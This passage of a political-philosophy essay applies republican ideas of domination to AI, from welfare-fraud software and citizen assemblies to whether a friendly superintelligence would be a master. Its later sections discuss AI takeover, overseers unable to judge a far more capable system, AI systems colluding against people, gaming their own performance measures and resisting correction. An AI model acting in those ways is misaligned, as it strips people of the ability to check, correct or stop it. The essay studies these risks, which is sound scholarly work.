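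A tribunal could restore the cleaner's payments, clear her name and compensate her for what she had lost. If it saw a hundred similar cases, it could order the agency to change the rule. But it could not tell the agency to spend the money on more caseworkers instead of software, because that is a political choice. She is best protected if claimants have both an assembly and a tribunal. A ledger could then be used to check that the next version of the model did not bring the old rule back.

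Even with the six questions, none of these arrangements lets claimants remove the head of the agency on their own. They share that power with all other voters, through the elected government. Bogiatzis-Gibbons would strengthen this indirect control by requiring a specific law before any agency uses a model for a purpose like this, so that officials could not buy one the way they buy ordinary office software.

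### Speed, expertise and capture

These protections take time and money. An assembly may need months to decide, while a developer may update its model several times in that time. A more practical approach would be for the assembly to approve a model's purpose and limits, then review only updates that go beyond them. Stopping a system should also be easier than starting one. If the fraud model began to flag thousands of innocent people, a tribunal could suspend it within days, and the assembly could take longer to decide whether to bring it back.

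Beltoft and colleagues found that delays can build up even when everybody means well. They simulated 1,000 citizens who proposed and challenged provisions for an AI constitution, and a committee of 50 that could handle 20 items a round. The citizens sent in 20 proposals each round, so every challenge added to the queue. With no hostile citizens, about 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds, which suggests that people can go unheard because a committee lacks the time to consider what they submit.

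Members of an assembly also need experts, who may steer them by choosing what they hear. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests a secretariat drawn from several disciplines, or experts who face hostile questions from the members. Claimants should be able to choose some of these experts, since a panel recommended by the software's seller might disagree about details but never ask whether the agency needs the software.

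The simulation also tested whether hostile citizens could capture the committee, which had half its seats filled by developers and half by citizens chosen by lot. The process still worked reliably with up to 55% of all citizens hostile when they tried to insert harmful provisions, and with up to 80% when they only flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, hostile citizens could do almost no damage, but Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this split reduces citizens' real power.

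The result depends on assuming that developers never act in bad faith. Republican theorists would reject that as a basis for institutional design because it treats developers as kindly masters. The simulation also gives every provision a hidden label as harmful or harmless, whereas members of a real committee would often disagree about which provisions were harmful. The simulation is useful for estimating delays, but it does not justify giving companies most of the seats. A safer arrangement would divide the trusted seats among groups with different interests, such as unions, disability organisations and consumer bodies, and let a court review their decisions.

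### When public control becomes state control

A government that can tell every developer which principles to train on has a powerful means of propaganda. It could hold a referendum on a vague text, appoint the people who interpret it, and then require every assistant to describe the government's record favourably. Control would have moved from several private developers to a single government that also commands the police. Abiri recognises the danger of concentrating too much authority in the state and prefers to divide it among the state, companies and civil society.

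Governments may also exempt themselves. Abiri points out that in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the company's contract set the limits because its published constitution did not govern the military's models. A public constitution would have the same weakness if the government could exclude its army, police and benefits offices.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons takes one safeguard from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, who wanted officials supervised by a branch of government separate from the executive and the legislature. Taiwan has such a body, the Control Yuan, which can audit the government and impeach officials. A similar body could restrict or shut down a government AI system. Where changing the constitution is too difficult, the legislature could appoint the board of an independent agency and allow its members to be dismissed only for good cause. That may be hard in the United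 States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the head of one such agency at will.

Even an independent agency can come under the control of a party that wins every election. Courts therefore need to protect basic liberties from both the agency and the assembly, including the freedom to publish and use models whose outputs contradict the government. A welfare agency also should not be able to choose the assembly's members, write its question, withhold evidence from the tribunal or cut either body's budget, because claimants would then again depend on the goodwill of the office that flagged them.

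## Could an AI system itself dominate people?

An assembly or a tribunal can restrain a welfare agency because people run the agency and other people can overrule them. An AI system that could outwit all these people would be much harder to restrain. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined computers taking control and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that becoming pets would be a disaster however kind our owners were.

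Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field, would be a kindly master, because people could live as they liked only for as long as it let them. Sparrow is replying to the many researchers who worry about superintelligence and want to ensure that it would be friendly and go on serving human interests.

### Sparrow's argument

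Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates Sparrow's argument as a series of premises. A slightly fuller version brings out the assumptions that most need testing:

1. A friendly superintelligence would be able to interfere with people's basic liberties.
2. It would be an agent, so whether it interfered would depend on its own will.
3. The people subject to it could not check its power.
4. An agent with unchecked power over people's basic liberties dominates them, however friendly it is.
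5. People should not create anything that would dominate them.

If all five are true, people should not create even a friendly superintelligence. Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks AI research might lead to one should reconsider doing the research.

Whether a superintelligence could interfere with people's liberties would depend on what it controlled. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, imagines many highly capable AIs that run crucial military and economic systems and use them to gain wealth, technology and political power. These AIs would plausibly be able to control people, even if they never chose to. Bales regards the case for expecting AI to gain that much power as speculative. But an AI would need far less power to threaten one person's basic liberties. Being able to dismiss her from her job might be enough.

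The claim that friendliness makes no difference rests on the republican view of the kindly master, so readers who reject that view will reject the claim too. Sparrow considers a superintelligence that asks people what they want and carries out their wishes. He answers that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must justify what they do in terms people accept, and people must be able to stop rulers who fail to convince them. A superintelligence that merely consulted people would meet only the first condition. People would also have good reason to try to please it, as cats and dogs do with their owners, so they would fail the eyeball test.

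On Pettit's view, a superintelligence that nobody has built does not dominate anyone yet. It is a danger to weigh by its probability, like the risk that strangers might one day conspire against you. But the companies that could build one already exist, and most of the people who would have to live with the result have no say in whether those companies build it.

### What would make an AI system a dominating agent?

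Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably, though not always, achieve some goal in varying circumstances, guided by how it represents its surroundings. This definition doesn't mention consciousness or a human body, and Pettit applies it to companies and teams of lifesavers. A republican who thinks a company can dominate people therefore can't exempt an AI system just because it isn't human.

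Many AI systems still don't meet Pettit's definition of an agent. A model that only gives each benefit claim a fraud score does not act to bring about any particular result, so it is closer to a measuring instrument than to an agent. A system that manages a warehouse is a better candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes workplaces where algorithms assign work, set efficiency standards, and penalize workers who miss them by cutting their hours or even dismissing them. The workers usually have no way to contest this. The encyclopedia suggests that this may be mastery without any agent as master. But if the software detects a backlog and moves or dismisses staff in whatever way will clear it, it seems to fit Pettit's definition, at least within the warehouse.

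Pettit's other condition is that a dominator must know about its power. Suppose the warehouse software has a password that would let it stop anybody's wages, but has no information about what the password does. It doesn't dominate the workers through that password, although a manager who knows about it might. If the software later represents stopping wages as something it could do, and takes this into account in its plans, it plausibly knows about the power in the sense Pettit requires. Outsiders may find it hard to tell when this has happened.

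It is less clear what would count as an AI system's own will. Software that pursues whatever goal the employer sets, and drops it when told to, seems to carry out the employer's will. Sparrow's superintelligence would be different because nobody could redirect it. Some researchers hope to guarantee that such a system would never want to harm people. Sparrow says this isn't enough, since the system could still harm them if it wanted to. He says its design would have to make that desire impossible, and he doubts that a system with such fixed desires would be an agent at all.

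Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. According to the encyclopedia, Pettit allows that an internal barrier can reduce domination if it disables someone as a deep-seated neurosis would, but that mere self-restraint cannot. A system that was unable to choose a certain kind of interference might therefore not dominate anybody in that respect. But its designers would have decided what it could never want, and people would need some control over those designers. Sparrow also warns that a machine's fixed idea of people's interests could come to differ from their own idea of them.

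### The people behind the system

Maas (2025) argues in *Freedom in the Digital Age* that domination occurs in the relationship between an AI system's "shapers", who develop and deploy it, and the people it affects. The shapers lack accountability, and wider social structures make their decisions even harder to challenge. On this view, the employer and the developer dominate the warehouse workers.

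This is the better description of most AI systems in use, because somebody can still change them or switch them off. It also stops an employer from blaming the software for a dismissal. One test of who holds the power is whether the people behind a system could make it stop if they wanted to. If they could not, they would no longer hold the power, and Sparrow's argument would apply. People can also have more than one master. A steward who runs an estate for an absent owner may dominate the tenants even though the owner could dismiss him, and an AI system and its developer could share power over people in the same way.

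Kolodny thinks only natural persons can subordinate anyone, so he has to look for the people behind the system. According to Pettit, Kolodny accepts that being "subject to alien power" may also be objectionable, but finds this less clear than the objection to being another person's inferior. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) point out that Kolodny has written favourably of laws inherited from the dead, who cannot be anybody's social superiors. They argue that automated systems cannot be social superiors either.

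If a superintelligence ruled everyone and no human had any special influence over it, no person would stand above another. Kolodny could object if it treated people badly, but he would have much less basis for objecting if it treated them well. This seems a better reason to doubt that hierarchy between people explains everything wrong with unaccountable rule than to welcome such a ruler.

### When people cannot judge their ruler

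Sparrow assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives another reason to think people could not check its power. Theories of democratic control assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, so people can understand and judge what their rulers do.

Legislators can control a central bank despite a modest gap in ability. They may not follow all of the bank's economics, but they can see whether inflation met its target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. These checks are fairly independent, so the others can still work if the bank explains itself badly. Rost argues that they would fail together if a ruler were far more capable than its overseers in every relevant way. The overseers could not tell whether its explanations were sound, whether it had performed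 well, or whether it had found a way round their sanctions.

Publishing more information about an AI system would not help people understand it if no human could follow its reasoning. Disclosure would have helped with COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool whose workings people could not see because its developer claimed them as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS in sentencing, but required warnings about its limits, including its secrecy.

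People might instead judge a superintelligence by its results, as patients judge surgeons. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimate AI rule, but sees two difficulties. A system that governed a whole economy would change so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it. It could also predict how people would measure its performance and influence the measurements. Both problems are more serious for economic policy than for many everyday services. Someone who waits three hours for help getting out of bed knows that the scheduling software has failed her, even if she cannot tell whether better software could have sent someone sooner with the same staff.

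Rost's conclusion is also partly true by definition, because a gap in ability counts as "radical" only once overseers can no longer judge well enough for the usual checks to work. The more informative claim is that several checks depend on this same ability to judge, so they could fail together. Rost considers a related objection that a ruler nobody can understand is bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards, and that central banks largely pass the test of accountability. This shows that not every expert body fails the standards, but it does not show at what point an AI system would.

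People can also lose control to much less capable systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. AI can weaken that ability by causing enough disruption, even if no AI system gains control. Conversely, people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system. Republican theorists would accept the warning but want a stricter definition, since a slave with a dependably kind master might meet this one.

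### Ways to keep a check

People could give an AI system power on condition that they can take it back. Rost imagines a system with a limited public role that human institutions must regularly renew and can suspend or end at any time. This works only if the system cannot resist or chooses not to. It might accept correction because its designers trained it to or because its own reasoning led it to, but either way people would depend on its willingness to comply. A design that no superintelligence could get round would be a real check, but nobody has shown how to build one. Without one, the system would be unable to resist only if it weren't capable enough, which is a reason to keep AI systems below the level at which they could.

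People may also find it too hard to use a power they still have, for instance if an agency's staff no longer know how to work without the software. The agency could keep enough trained staff to take over from the software, and have them practise doing so.

The law could confine an AI system to one task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Rost describes three ways such a limit could fail. Legislatures impressed by the system's work might give it more tasks. The system might exceed its powers in an emergency and receive approval afterwards. The boundaries of its task might also be unclear, since a treaty on energy affects transport, trade and defence. Roman dictators were similarly limited to six-month terms, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus resigned within sixteen days, once the crisis was over, but he belonged to a community that could have made him suffer for staying on.

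A legislature that hands tasks to an AI system one at a time is the hardest case to object to, because each step may be democratic. If every power expired unless legislators renewed it, they would at least have to keep deciding whether the system should hold it. Expiry would not help if the system ignored the law and no court could enforce it.

Other AI systems might narrow the gap in ability by testing a powerful system's claims, looking for signs of deception, and explaining its decisions in terms people understand. Rost notes that weaker supervisors can already partly oversee stronger models, and suggests that several systems with different aims could check one another.

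But the systems might also cooperate against people. Bales says AI systems might have better ways of cooperating with one another than with humans. They would then be like the three masters who can easily agree to act together. Bales also suggests that systems that care about people might build institutions to protect them from systems that don't. People would then be safer but would depend on their protectors' goodwill. Popular control requires that people can choose, instruct and dismiss the AI systems that oversee others. This is most realistic if each overseer has a narrow job whose results people can verify for themselves.

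All three remedies work better when the gap in ability is smaller. If a superintelligence were as superior as Sparrow supposes, none of them would reliably check it.

### Is domination ever worth accepting?

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denies that this would necessarily be bad. A perfectly good God could also interfere in people's choices without being under their control, and they could neither overthrow God nor meet God as equals. Luck argues that anyone persuaded by Sparrow's argument should therefore also hope that God does not exist. He expects many people to reject that conclusion, and thinks they should give up the idea that we should want to be completely free.

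Luck asks us to imagine a decadent future humanity that plans to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI system that could never act against human interests would allow the attack, while one able to do so would prevent it. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI system dominates humanity. He recommends "optimal" freedom, which means being as free as possible while still allowing for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to. Parents have a similar power over their children, and removing it completely would do more harm than good.

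The example shows that somebody should be able to stop humanity from committing an atrocity, but not that whoever stops it should be free from any check. The aliens would be affected people too, with a strong claim to share in that check. As for parents, courts can remove children from abusive ones, and most children eventually grow up. Luck does not claim that adults are relevantly like children.

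The comparison with God also leaves out the risk of error. People who hope that a perfectly good being exists take its goodness for granted, but a company that builds a superintelligence may get its character wrong, and Luck is not confident that a friendly one would be the right sort of ruler. But Luck is right that freedom is not the only thing that matters. Sparrow also allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI system's pets, and insists only that they recognise this as a threat instead of a promise.

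### Rule by automation

Sparks and Jayaram consider much simpler systems than Sparrow does and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that governments can reduce domination by letting automated systems apply the law in place of officials. Their example of the problem is a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Citizens may have had an equal say over the law and may be able to complain afterwards, but whether they are searched still depends on the officer's choice. Pettit accepts official discretion under conditions like these, provided that people have good grounds to trust the officials and that the law rests on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram think this discretion still leaves people dependent on an official's choice.

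A red-light camera, by contrast, has no will of its own. Nobody has to flatter it or worry about its mood, and it treats every driver the same way.

One objection is that an automated system is only a tool of the people who set it up. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a rule fixed in advance at least lets people know where they stand. They add that for a system to be more than its makers' tool, the people's representatives should be responsible for introducing it, those it affects should be able to contest its decisions, and those decisions should depend only on factors that everybody can accept. A bank's loan algorithm that served only the bankers' interests would not meet these conditions.

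Sparks and Jayaram's argument is convincing for red-light cameras but less so for decisions that require judgement. A simple system cannot apply a standard like "reasonable suspicion" until someone turns it into a precise rule, and that person gains much of the discretion that officers lose. A system that could interpret the standard itself might have something like a will, and Sparks and Jayaram exclude such advanced AI from their argument. Discretion can also protect people. In Allegheny County, for example, staff reduced the algorithm's racial disparity by using their own judgement.

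Sparks and Jayaram also admit to some unease. Most people would be uncomfortable receiving a prison sentence from a machine, even if the sentence were perfectly just. One explanation is that a human judge could have been in the defendant's place. But a society that chose its lifelong rulers at random in childhood would not be a democracy, even though anyone could have been chosen.

Sparks and Jayaram prefer the explanation that people can judge a human judge in return. A defendant can blame or resent the judge, and the judge can feel that blame or resentment. Nobody can sensibly resent a red-light camera. Its designers are responsible for its rules, but they are far from any particular case and can say that they didn't foresee it. Sparks and Jayaram leave open whether a democratic community needs this kind of blame, or whether being able to criticise a system and complain about it is enough.

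Blame seems to matter less than the power to change a decision. A claimant who can resent her caseworker but cannot appeal is worse off than one who can have a machine's decision overturned. But claimants should still be able to find someone who has to answer for the decision. An agency could let software handle routine claims, name an official who must answer to claimants for its rules, and let them appeal to a human tribunal. Sparks and Jayaram accept that human appeals bring back some discretion, but here the claimant would decide when to appeal, and the tribunal would have to give her its reasons.
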